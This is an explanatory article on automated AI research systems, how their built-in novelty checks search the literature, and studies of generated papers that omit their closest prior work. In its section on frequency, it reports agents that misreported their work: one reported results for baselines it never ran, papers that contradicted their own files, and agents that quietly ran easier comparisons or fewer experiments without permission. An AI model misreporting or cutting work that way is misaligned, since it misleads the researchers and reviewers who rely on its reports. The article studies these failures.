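# Missing prior-work baselines in automatically generated research: why novelty checks fail and how to test them

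## Automated papers, baselines and novelty checks: the background

An automated research system uses AI models to carry out a research project, from the idea to the finished paper, with little or no human help. The best-known systems work on machine learning, where most experiments run on a computer. Their papers have the usual parts, including a table in which a new method does better than some older ones. If the table leaves out the recent work closest to the idea, a reader cannot tell whether the idea is new or whether it improves on the best available methods.

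### From idea to paper

In an invented example, someone asks a system to improve programs that recognise birds from field recordings. Wind spoils many such recordings. The system proposes to measure the wind noise in the half second before a bird starts to sing, subtract it from the rest of the recording, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, here species). It names the method QuietStart.

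To produce a paper, a system typically works through six stages: idea, novelty check, experiment plan, experiments, writing and review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how one system, The AI Scientist, does this. *Nature* published the article in March 2026 with the same authors in a different order, so it is also cited as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026).

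The AI Scientist starts from a research area that the user names and generates a collection of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and a proposed experiment. The next step is the novelty check, in which a system searches the literature to decide whether an idea is new enough to pursue. The language model searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a large database of papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to what it finds. In the example, the system would run a few queries about wind and birdsong, read the abstracts it gets back, and keep QuietStart. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes the first version of the system, the model also had to score each idea's novelty from 1 to 10 while writing it down. The prompt for that step contained the task, the starting code and the model's own earlier ideas, but no papers, so the model could compare the idea with published work only from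 memory.

The experiment plan specifies the data, what to measure and which existing methods to run for comparison. The AI Scientist drafts the plan together with the idea. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents a separate planning step after the novelty check.

The system then runs the experiments. In one mode of The AI Scientist, people supply a code template that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm, and the system carries out its plan starting from that code. The template makes it easy to compare results with that algorithm, but any other comparison takes extra work. In the other mode, the system writes its own starting code, tunes it, carries out the research plan and finishes with ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much that part contributed.

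The system then writes the paper, filling in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It queries Semantic Scholar over 20 rounds for papers to cite, and writes a justification for each citation. Finally, an automated reviewer produces five reviews of the paper, and a further pass combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Not every system has such fixed stages. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the agents produced paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they do not claim that all of it is new. They estimate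 that a full review would take them months.

### Baselines and the two claims

A baseline is an existing method that someone runs or quotes for comparison with a new one. Yamada and colleagues also use the word for the first working version of their system's own code, so an entry in the system's logs about a finished baseline may have nothing to do with anyone else's method.

Suppose QuietStart's paper contains two baselines in the proper sense, a plain classifier without noise removal and a general-purpose noise filter from 2015, and QuietStart beats both. The paper makes a novelty claim, that nobody has done this before, and an advantage claim, that the method does better than what exists.

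The example also includes two earlier papers, both invented. A 2023 journal article on whale calls and ship engines measures the engine noise during the second before each call and subtracts it. A June 2025 preprint, posted only on the public server arXiv, addresses the bird problem by mixing artificial wind into the training recordings, so that the classifier learns to ignore wind. If anyone had run all five methods on the same windy recordings, the table would have looked like this.

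| Method | Year | Birds recognised correctly | In QuietStart's paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 2012 | 78% | yes |
| General noise filter | 2015 | 80% | yes |
| QuietStart | new | 84% | yes |
| Noise subtraction for whale calls | 2023 | 84% | no |
| Training with artificial wind | 2025 | 88% | no |

Closest prior work means the earlier paper or papers that share most with an idea in problem, method or finding. The whale article is closest in method. It reduces the novelty claim to "first to try this on birds", and because it matches QuietStart's score, it also removes the claimed advantage. The wind preprint is closest in problem. It doesn't affect the novelty claim, since adding wind to training data is a different idea, but it refutes the advantage claim entirely. A system that looks only for papers resembling its own idea could therefore find all of them and still publish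 a misleading table.

Both are missing baselines, meaning methods that existed before the cutoff date, bear directly on one of the paper's claims, and are absent from its comparison. The second condition is needed because hundreds of papers on birdsong could go into the table, and leaving out most of them does no harm.

Anyone who disputes a novelty claim should be able to name the earlier paper that already contains the idea or part of it. Naming that paper is called attribution. Under the *Main Track Handbook* of NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, human reviewers who argue that a submission lacks novelty should supply references.

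### Three points at which a baseline goes missing

The whale article can drop out of QuietStart's paper at three different points.

The system may never find the article because it searches for wind, birds and song, while the article is about vessels, hydrophones and whales. One of the traps that Zhang and colleagues list for their agents is an idea that exists under a different name, because vocabulary varies between subfields.

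The search may also find the article, but the system fails to recognise it as close. Suppose a broader query about noise in animal recordings returns it in sixth place. Because the abstract mentions whales and ships, the model classifies it as a different application. QuietStart passes the novelty check, and the related-work section may even cite the article as an example of research on marine sound. If QuietStart were new and the system rejected it because of a loosely related paper, that would be a false alarm. Making the check stricter to avoid missing prior work tends to produce more false alarms.

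Third, the system may recognise the article as close but never run its method. Perhaps the whale researchers released no code, or the attempt to reimplement the method crashed and time ran out. Zhang and colleagues count a baseline that appears in the plan but not in the code as one form of mismatch between plan and execution. The order of the stages can also leave a method untested. The AI Scientist searches for citations after the experiments, so a paper first found during writing can still be cited in the related-work section, but the results table is already complete. The workflow that Yamada and colleagues describe has no step that returns the system to the experiments to run another method.

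These failures need different repairs. More or better queries help with the first, and a more careful comparison of methods helps with the second. For the third, somebody has to use the computing time to run the baseline or else weaken the claim. The failures also leave different traces. If the finished paper describes the whale method correctly but gives no number for it, the system either never ran it or never reported the run. If the paper does not mention whales, a reader needs the search logs to tell whether the search missed the article or the system read it and dismissed it.

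### How a system searches the literature

A novelty check compares an idea with a reference pool, the set of earlier papers available to it. The pool may be a whole database or a small collection assembled for a test. It often contains only part of each paper. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs several novelty checks through a common test and supplies each earlier paper as a title and an abstract. If the whale researchers had mentioned their subtraction step only in the methods section, a check working from abstracts would have had little chance of matching it.

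Keyword search is the oldest way to look through such a pool, and BM25 is its standard formula. It scores each paper by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words much more weight than common ones. In a collection of 100,000 abstracts, the usual version of the formula gives a word found in only ten abstracts a weight of about 9.2, and a word found in half of them about 0.7. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula discounts long documents because they contain more words of every kind. BM25 works very well when the searcher knows the right term. But a query about removing wind noise from birdsong shares almost nothing with an abstract about vessels and whale calls except "noise", which carries little weight because it is common in any collection on sound.

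Text embeddings are meant to handle differences in wording. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors. This is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. An embedding search has a fair chance of placing "whale call" near "birdsong" although they have no word in common. But it measures a blend of topic, method and phrasing. Dozens of papers about birds in bad weather may come out nearer to QuietStart than the whale article does because they share its topic, even though none of them contains its idea.

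A citation index such as Semantic Scholar records which works each paper cites and which later works cite it, and programs can query these records. If QuietStart's search had turned up a survey of animal-sound recognition, the system could have checked the survey's references and the papers that cite it, and might have reached the whale article without guessing any of its vocabulary. The method is weakest for the newest papers, which few others have cited yet and which often matter most for an advantage claim. Part of the literature is also closed to the agents, and Gusev and Bernal Neira leave open what "new" should mean in that case.

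All of these tools return a ranked list, and the system reads only a fixed number of papers from the top, often written *k*. Among the checks that Liu and colleagues test, one compares an idea with the eight nearest papers and another with the top ten. With *k* = 10, the system does not read the paper ranked eleventh, however relevant it is. Raising *k* takes more computing and gives the model more near misses to sort through.

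Researchers usually measure a search by its recall, the share of the relevant papers that it finds. If five relevant papers exist and four of them are among the ten results, recall is 80%. Recall counts all relevant papers equally, but a single one can disprove a novelty claim. If the missing paper is the whale article, the novelty check fails despite the 80% recall.

### The cutoff date and the rules on recent work

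A search cannot find papers published after it was run. Every judgment about a missing baseline therefore needs a cutoff date, after which publications no longer count as prior work for a given paper or test. This date differs from a model's training cutoff, which is when its training data end. Liu and colleagues set March 2026 as the cutoff for their test and used only models whose training data ended earlier, to reduce the chance that a model would recognise later papers from memory.

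Each conference sets its own cutoff date for what counts as prior work, and the two that matter most here do it differently. NeurIPS treats papers that appeared online after March 1, 2026 as contemporaneous with submissions to its 2026 meeting. Reviewers will generally not reject a submission over a comparison with such work, but authors should still cite and discuss it, and run experimental comparisons as far as feasible. The rule applies equally to arXiv preprints and published papers. Any paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work, whatever its date. This last provision may constrain an automated system more than a person, because the system's logs can show exactly which papers the model had read before it settled on an idea.

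ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is more lenient. Its 2026 reviewer guide sets a two-month window. For the September 24, 2025 deadline, authors did not have to compare their work with anything published at a peer-reviewed venue on or after July 24, or with papers available only on arXiv, however old. ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite such papers if they know of them, but reviewers may not reject a submission for lacking the comparison. The previous year's guide left more to the reviewers' judgment. It gave the window as four months, but its dates were only three months apart, so it is safer to copy the date from these guides than the number of months.

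ICLR's 2027 author guidelines contain no rule on concurrent work, so anyone judging a submission should consult the 2027 reviewer guide before relying on the 2026 wording. They should also check the deadline, which is September 16, 2026 in the author guidelines but September 25 in the call for papers. A window counted back from the deadline would shift by nine days depending on which date is used.

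Under the 2026 rules, the whale article, in a journal since 2023, counts as prior work at both conferences. The wind preprint counts in full at NeurIPS. At ICLR, QuietStart could leave it out of the table and reviewers could not reject the paper for that, although the preprint beats QuietStart's method by four points. The rule only settles what reviewers may hold against the authors, and QuietStart is still not better than existing work. ICLR exempts unpublished papers because authors may not know about them. This was always a concession to people with limited time to read, and it is harder to extend to software that can query arXiv in seconds. An auditor checking whether the claims are true should go by the date a paper first became public, and use the conference's date only to check whether the authors broke a rule.

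The human authors remain responsible. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires them to disclose when an AI model proposed or refined their hypotheses, and its sample wording mentions a manual literature survey to check AI-generated ideas for plagiarism. ICLR only recommends disclosing AI help in identifying relevant literature. A reader may therefore learn from the paper that QuietStart was a model's idea, but not whether any person looked for the whale article.

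## How often generated papers leave out the closest prior work

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on how often real generated papers leave out their closest prior work the way QuietStart did. None of them counts missing baselines, so they give no percentage, but they include one well-described case and several counts of closely related failures.

### A data-cleaning paper without its nearest neighbour

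The case comes from a May 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Their test bed, ResearchArena, gives a general-purpose coding agent a computer science topic and short guidelines. The agent then does everything from choosing an idea to revising the paper. The researchers tested Claude Code (Anthropic, Opus 4.6), Codex (OpenAI, GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (Moonshot AI, K2.5), all of which now have newer models. The 13 topics included compiler optimization, data cleaning, computer vision and privacy. Each agent worked on each topic three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

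All 117 papers went through three kinds of review. First, an AI reviewer built at Stanford read only the manuscript. Then, in artifact-aware review, the three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and result files. Finally, two of the researchers together examined each paper, its files and the earlier reviews. They judged that none of the papers met the standard of a leading conference, mainly because the experiments were weak. About half the papers were underpowered, for instance because the agent used one small dataset or a single random seed. The paper contradicted its own files in 5% of cases for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code. Kimi Code sometimes reported results for baselines it had never run.

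Zhang and colleagues describe six of the papers in more detail, including *Characterizing Operator Interaction Effects in Data Cleaning Pipelines*, by Claude Code. A data-cleaning pipeline applies several repair steps, or operators, in sequence, such as removing duplicates and then filling in missing values, and each step can help or harm the next. An earlier work, ShapleyPipe, had already covered much of this topic. Zhang and colleagues call the agent's paper highly similar to ShapleyPipe, but the paper neither cites it nor compares against it. They conclude that without this baseline the paper cannot convincingly establish novelty or an advantage.

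The name ShapleyPipe refers to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the parts that produced it. Claude Code had evidently learned the technique, because two of its three papers on compilers proposed ShapleyPass, which applies the same idea to the steps of a compiler. So it was probably missing one particular paper rather than general knowledge of the technique.

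The data-cleaning paper still got respectable scores. The manuscript-only reviewer gave it 5.60 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with an average of 5.59 for 100 human-written papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025. The three reviewers in the artifact-aware review gave it a mean score of 5.33, well below the 8 needed for acceptance, but only one of the 117 papers scored higher. The reviewing agents were instructed to run at least five online searches before judging novelty, and to give no more than 4 for novelty if they found a substantially similar method. We can't tell from the mean score whether any of the three found ShapleyPipe, but if one did, it had little effect on the paper's rank among the 117.

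The agent's records may show whether its search missed ShapleyPipe. During ideation, each agent had to save its key reference papers in a folder, and Zhang and colleagues released the papers with their code and logs.

### Old baselines in spite of the instructions

Zhang and colleagues also report that all three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own related-work sections mentioned newer ones. In those cases, the search had found newer work, but the agents tended to leave it out of the comparison.

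They don't report how many papers have this problem. In discussing the ShapleyPipe case, they write only that "many" agent-generated papers compare mainly with older or easier baselines and overlook the most important recent or closely related ones.

Limited computing power could be one reason generated papers leave out the closest prior work, since recent methods often need a lot of it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the eight topics that need graphics processors, using Codex on much more powerful hardware, and the papers' average artifact-aware score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They did not report whether the hardware changed the choice of baselines, so that question remains open.

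The agents had clear instructions on all of this. Zhang and colleagues told them to search arXiv, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar with the newest papers first, starting with the last six months, then the last one to two years, and only then the classic work. Before committing to an idea, the agents had to verify that it was new, a step marked "CRITICAL - do not skip". This meant searching for the problem as well as the method, checking whether the idea was a special case of something more general, and reading the related-work sections of the nearest papers. The guidelines even warned that missing baselines are a common failure of AI-generated ideas. For the experiments, the agents had to plan at least two meaningful baselines, "one simple, one strong/recent", and give each the same effort as their own method. (These are the guidelines for machine learning topics. Those for databases and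 the other fields had the same structure.)

Instruction alone, then, did not prevent the failure. The wording does have gaps that anyone writing similar instructions could close:

- The slash in "strong/recent" lets a strong method from 2018 pass.
- A minimum of two baselines is easy to meet. QuietStart, with its plain classifier and its noise filter from 2015, arguably meets it.
- No line says that the paper closest to the idea must be one of the baselines.
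- When citing, the agents were to prefer published papers over arXiv preprints, although the newest work often exists only as a preprint.

Zhang and colleagues did not also run the agents without the guidelines. The guidelines may well have improved the papers.

The two researchers who inspected every paper could have replaced "many" with a count, but they deliberately left novelty to the AI reviewers. They considered novelty subjective, unlike a reported number, which anyone can check against a results file. They also noted that leading conferences warn reviewers against rejecting a paper for lack of novelty alone. These are fair reasons for not grading how original an idea is, but they apply less well to missing baselines. Once someone has named ShapleyPipe, its absence from the reference list and the results table is as easy to verify as a wrong number. The hard part is identifying the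 closest prior work for 117 papers in 13 fields. The study shows that the failure occurs and that the researchers saw it often, but it gives no rate.

### One baseline by design, and easier comparisons by choice

The designers of some systems narrow the comparison with prior work before the agent starts. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives one published paper with its code, proposes an improvement, and edits the code until the result beats that paper's method. It then runs ablations and writes up the results. The system never has to run any other existing method.

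They submitted three of its papers to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference at which AI systems are the main authors and the reviewers. The AI reviewers liked the ablations and the clear presentation. Among the weaknesses they listed small improvements, modest novelty and the lack of any comparison with other methods, and the conference rejected all three papers. Miyai and colleagues agreed that comparing with the starting paper alone is not enough. They explained that a wider comparison would require choosing suitable methods and reproducing them accurately, which in their view was beyond autonomous systems at the time, so a person would have to do it. (The reviews concern an earlier version of the system, but Miyai and colleagues say that they mostly apply to the later papers as well.)

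One of the three starting papers appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. A method that beats it in late 2025 may still perform worse than methods published in the two years between, and readers could not tell this from the generated paper. Despite the narrow comparison, DeepReviewer, an AI model trained to score papers, gave the three generated papers an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 4.50 for the next best of the six systems in the comparison. Miyai and colleagues had picked those three as the best of 18, but the average for all 18 was 5.30. They also describe their novelty check, which relies on Semantic Scholar, as fragile and incomplete.

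Three papers are too few to estimate a rate. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 135 papers written by newer models. The group, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked ten scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up would have to contain. Nine agents each wrote one follow-up to each of the 15 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission against checklists built from the scientists' conditions. None satisfied every condition, and 114 failed the integrity part, most often because the paper did not match its code or the reported numbers contradicted the records.

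Several of their counts come close to the question of missing baselines:

- 63 of the 135 submissions (47%) did not meet the requirements on literature or originality. The failures were much more common among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (34 of 45), than among proprietary ones (29 of 90). GPT-6 Astra failed on only 2 of 15, though it was also the judge.
- At least 69 fell short of the requirements on reproducing baselines.
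- 15 misreported a baseline's results.
- In 21 of 64 runs that the researchers checked by hand, the agent had reduced the work without permission, by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or narrowing the objective.

None of these figures counts missing comparisons separately. The 63 failures combine poor coverage of the literature with lack of originality, and the 21 runs combine easier comparisons with smaller experiments. The task also removes much of the difficulty, because a scientist who knows the field supplies a direction that, as far as they know, is unpublished, and the agent receives the most relevant earlier paper and its code. An agent that picks its own topic has to find that paper first, so I expect more trouble with the literature outside this benchmark, but we can't tell from the 47% how much more. The benchmark also adds a second piece of evidence about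 instructions, because the agents could read every condition in the task description before they began.

*A Society of AI Scientists*, dated November 19, 2026 (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*), is the largest of the five studies. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared them on a common server and reviewed each other's work. The researchers compared 166 papers accepted by major conferences with the agents' 125 core studies on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, while 11% of the agents' studies did.

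This is weak evidence that the agents' comparisons were poor, because most of their studies diagnosed a problem in a testbed the agents had built and proposed no fix. Without a new method, a study has no claim of advantage for a missing baseline to undermine. The human papers had also passed peer review at selective conferences, while the agents' studies had gone through no such selection. Maier reports no count of missing comparisons.

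### How often somebody had already published the idea

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) comes closest to measuring how often these omissions occur, although it examines only the novelty claim. In an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), experts who had no particular reason to suspect copying rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source.

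The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these, all new proposals on language processing, using Si and colleagues' code and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were examples that developers had already shown publicly, four proposals from Si and colleagues and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts counted only sources available by April 2024. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers piece by piece). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source papers' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

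After this step, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, seven with a 5 and five with a 4. Including six more documents whose scores the source authors had not confirmed raises the share to 36%. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 public examples.

One of those five, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", shows how such a match can escape notice. It proposes a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Each part of its method corresponds to a part of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, who confirmed the match. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" corresponds to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected). The experts in the earlier experiment had not noticed the match.

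The 12 cases are solid, and the design is good at tracing a proposal to its source. Each case has a named source whose authors agreed, and Gupta and Pruthi published the scores and explanations for others to check. Authors may be inclined to see their own work in someone else's proposal, but in four instances they lowered the expert's score by two points or more.

Gupta and Pruthi's 24% figure is less useful as a general rate. Experts who presume plagiarism may see more of it than there is, and they chose which three of five proposals to examine. But they had limited time, and Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is probably higher. Gupta and Pruthi did not ask anyone to search human-written proposals with the same suspicion, so the result cannot show that AI systems borrow more than people do. The figure also comes from tests of 2024 models. Of the 50 documents, 40 were proposals, so they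 had no results or comparison tables, and Gupta and Pruthi did not count missing baselines in the ten complete papers. Still, if a proposal matches a 2023 method piece by piece, that method should be the first baseline.

They also tested which step of automatic detection fails. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to recognise the copying. Both models recognised about 89% of the copies when shown the source alongside. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 51% and GPT-4o 69%. Most of the failures therefore came from the search. This fits the ShapleyPipe case, where an agent that knew the technique missed the paper.

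The 936-agent study also includes a weaker measure of novelty. Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 matched human preprints without being told who had written them. Maier reports that the human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. This difference deserves little weight, because a model that is given only the manuscript can hardly detect an earlier paper that the manuscript leaves out, unless it happens to recall it. Also, all 21 text-only AI judges that the researchers tested with scrambled text in the same project failed this basic check.

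### Results in mathematics

A mathematical proof doesn't need a baseline, so omitting prior work affects only the paper's claim to novelty. Software such as Lean can check every step of a proof, but not whether someone has already proved the theorem.

In the best-known case, Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found existing papers with the solutions. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The literature search worked very well, since it found solutions that were missing from the list. The mistake was to treat the list as proof that the results were new.

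Gusev and Bernal Neira recount a dispute over credit from September 2026. OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. The day before, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs of the same kind of breakdown for two related systems of equations. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after word of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says that its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to Codex. The earlier proofs concern different equations, so OpenAI's result isn't a rediscovery. But the closest prior work was only one day old, so no search of the published literature during OpenAI's 88-hour run could have found it until the very end.

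OpenAI also said that month, before publication, that the same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems. Each solution still needs its own literature search before anyone can call it new. Recording how many of those searches find an earlier solution would measure rediscovery more directly than any of the five studies does.

### What each study measured

| Study | What the researchers measured | Number of papers | What they left unmeasured |
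|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Review scores, underpowered experiments, mismatches between paper and files; missing baselines described without a count | 117 | How many papers lack their closest prior work |
| Gupta and Pruthi | Overlap between each method and earlier papers, confirmed by the earlier authors | 50 (40 proposals, 10 complete papers) | Missing baselines; the rate for human-written work |
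| Miyai and colleagues | AI reviewers' scores and criticisms; the researchers' own check for errors | 18 scored, 3 examined closely | How the methods compare with anything except their starting papers |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether each submission met the conditions set by a scientist | 135 | Missing comparisons as a separate category; agents that choose their own topic |
| The 936-agent study, as reported by Maier | Novelty and rigour ratings; share of studies with a fix that beats the strongest baseline | 936 in all; 202 rated, 125 compared by subject | Missing comparisons |

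## How built-in novelty checks work and where they miss papers

Most of the failures in Gupta and Pruthi's detection test came from the search, and the novelty check inside an automated research system usually runs only a short search. Liu and colleagues surveyed the checks in more than a dozen systems and found that one looks at up to 100 papers, another at no more than 15, and some at none.

### Checks that search the literature

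In the first version of The AI Scientist, which works from a code template, the novelty check receives the idea's name and title, two to four sentences on the planned experiment, and the model's own scores for the idea. The model writes a query, and Semantic Scholar returns up to ten papers, each with its title, abstract, venue, year and number of citations. The model then gives a decision or writes another query, for up to ten rounds. It therefore receives at most 100 different papers, and fewer if the search results overlap. If it gives no decision by then, the software treats the idea as not new and discards it.

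That default is less strict than it sounds because it applies only when the model never reaches a decision. A model that finds nothing in two queries about wind and birdsong can immediately label QuietStart as new, and the software accepts that label.

The design is still in use. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), which describes a system for brain-imaging research in psychiatry, includes a novelty prompt with the same rounds and the same "Decision made" wording. According to the prompt, a query works best if the model can "recall the exact name of the paper you are looking for", or its authors. The sample query is "attention is all you need", the title of a famous 2017 paper. This advice is good for fetching a known paper, but a novelty check mainly needs to find papers the model can't recall, including everything that appeared after its training data ended.

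The second version of The AI Scientist, which needs no template, can query Semantic Scholar while it is still forming an idea, rather than relying only on a check afterwards (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025). Each search returns ten papers, sorted by citation count. Liu and colleagues found no separate novelty verdict in this version. The model puts what it learns into the proposal's related-work text, and a person picks the idea to run.

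Probably only the first version of The AI Scientist discards ideas that are too similar to existing work. Yamada and colleagues describe the system in general as doing this, but their detailed account of the template-free version mentions only refining proposals using search results. Searching early can steer a model away from a known idea, but the same model writes the idea, the search queries and the explanation of how the idea differs from earlier work, and nothing in the software makes it drop the idea.

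CoI-Agent (short for Chain of Ideas) develops an idea from a chain of papers ordered to follow the progress of a line of research. To check novelty, it runs up to three search queries and reads the titles and abstracts of five results for each. The model then judges whether any of these papers is so similar that the idea would amount to near-plagiarism. If so, it names the paper, and the system generates a new idea taking that paper into account. If the search returns nothing, the idea passes, even if the queries were simply too specific to match any paper.

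The pipeline that Si and colleagues built to compare human and AI proposals starts with about 4,000 ideas. It first removes any idea whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of another idea, which leaves about 200. This step only removes duplicates among the model's own ideas. Later, the model searches the literature by keyword and compares the proposal with the retrieved papers one at a time. The pipeline rejects the proposal if any paper has both the same problem and the same approach. According to the survey, the model checks ten abstracts, while the version that Liu and colleagues ran scores the retrieved papers and compares the proposal with the top five.

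This is a reasonable test for duplicates but a poor way to find baselines. The whale article applies QuietStart's approach to a different problem, and the 2025 wind preprint addresses QuietStart's problem with a different approach. The model could find both papers, correctly answer no to both questions, and approve the idea even though its two most important competitors are in the search results.

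*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the survey's, describes a pipeline of 23 stages. In the eighth stage, three AI agents debate possible hypotheses, and the system writes up two to four of them, each with an argument for its novelty and a list of required baselines. The survey found that this stage includes a keyword check, which runs up to five queries of 15 results each across OpenAlex (another large paper index), Semantic Scholar and arXiv, and adds the papers the system collected earlier. The software then calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of keywords two texts share divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. No language model compares the ideas.

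Suppose the software extracts eight keywords from each text in the QuietStart example:

- QuietStart: wind, noise, birdsong, recording, subtraction, classifier, species, pause
- Whale article: ship, engine, noise, hydrophone, whale, call, subtraction, detection
- Wind preprint: wind, noise, birdsong, recording, classifier, training, mixing, robustness

QuietStart and the whale article have 14 distinct keywords between them and share two, for a similarity of 0.14. QuietStart and the wind preprint have 11 and share five, for a similarity of 0.45. The version that Liu and colleagues tested used a threshold of 0.25, so on keywords alone, the check would flag the preprint, which contains a different idea, and miss the article that contains QuietStart's idea.

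The check then recommends proceeding, differentiating the idea from earlier work, or aborting. This recommendation is only advice to a human user and doesn't stop the pipeline. AutoResearchClaw also has a fully automatic mode with no human involved, where even a recommendation to abort may have no effect.

### Systems that only rate or rank their own ideas

Other systems never compare an idea with newly retrieved papers before the experiments. Agent Laboratory searches arXiv for its literature review, five results at a time, but only checks whether the papers are relevant. A reviewer model scores originality once the paper is finished. ResearchAgent has a critic that rates an idea's originality from 1 to 5 and suggests improvements. The critic doesn't search for papers and gets its references without abstracts, and ResearchAgent never rejects an idea because of a low rating.

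AI-Researcher writes five ideas and has a model pick the most novel with the search tools switched off, so it always selects one, even if all five have already been published. VirSci and Robin also choose among their own candidates. In VirSci, several agents vote after retrieving earlier papers. Robin, which works on biology, prepares a literature report on each candidate and compares the candidates in pairs. Novelty is one of its five criteria, and a person chooses what to test in the laboratory.

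In Google's AI Co-Scientist, a quick first review uses only the model's memory to discard ideas that appear to be already known. A fuller review then searches the web or a collection that the scientist provides.

The table summarises the survey's findings. Where the software has no explicit rule for an empty search, the last column gives the outcome implied by the rest of its design.

| System | What it searches | Papers it sees | What it decides | If the search finds nothing |
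|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | Semantic Scholar | Up to 100 | New or not new; discards the rest | The model can declare the idea new; without a decision after ten rounds, the software discards it |
| AI Scientist, second version | Semantic Scholar, while forming the idea | 10 per search | No verdict; a person picks an idea | The idea stays available |
| CoI-Agent | Results of up to three queries | Up to 15 | Similar or not; regenerates similar ideas | The idea passes |
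| Si and colleagues | Results of keyword queries | 5 or 10 compared closely | Same problem and same approach, paper by paper | The idea passes |
| AutoResearchClaw | OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv | Up to 75, plus those collected earlier | Proceed, differentiate or abort, as advice | The pipeline continues |
| ResearchAgent | Nothing at this step | None beyond its fixed collection | Originality from 1 to 5 | Makes no difference |
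| Agent Laboratory | arXiv, for the literature review | 5 per search | Relevance only | The pipeline continues |
| AI-Researcher | Nothing at this step | A fixed reference list | The most novel of five ideas | One idea still wins |
| VirSci | Earlier papers, for each idea | Those retrieved for the candidates | The agents' preferred idea | One idea still wins |
| Robin | Literature, before the ranking | One report per candidate | An order of preference | The ranking still goes ahead |
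| AI Co-Scientist | Nothing at first, then the web or a supplied collection | None at first | Discards known ideas at the first review | The first review doesn't depend on a search |

Liu and colleagues also tested several of these checks, and a later section covers the results. They replaced each live search with a ranking of a small fixed collection, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the real searches miss a paper. The weaknesses described next follow from the checks' designs, which do not show how often each weakness occurs in practice.

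### Where the searches lose papers

Vocabulary is the most likely reason for a search to miss the whale article. Every check that relies on keyword queries has this problem, and AutoResearchClaw has it twice because it also compares the papers by keywords. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a survey of systems that generate research ideas, points to part of the cause. One group of systems, including CoI-Agent and the second AI Scientist, bases the query on the whole idea or the research goal rather than on a particular gap in the idea. The query therefore repeats the model's own wording. If that wording includes an invented term, such as the "resonance graph" in the proposal that matched Lin and colleagues' paper, the query may find nothing, and CoI-Agent counts an empty result as a pass.

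Some newer systems try to find papers that describe the same idea in different words. The novelty agent in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) combines synonyms in its queries and adds an embedding search for papers with non-standard terminology. *HARPA* (2025) rewrites a claim in four increasingly general forms before searching. A search for "removing background noise measured just before an animal call" is much more likely to find the work on whales.

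A filter on subject area can remove relevant papers that a search has found. AutoResearchClaw screens the papers it has collected for a match with the research domain before it extracts notes. Even if an early query found the whale article, this screening could keep it out of the notes the system later uses to develop its hypotheses.

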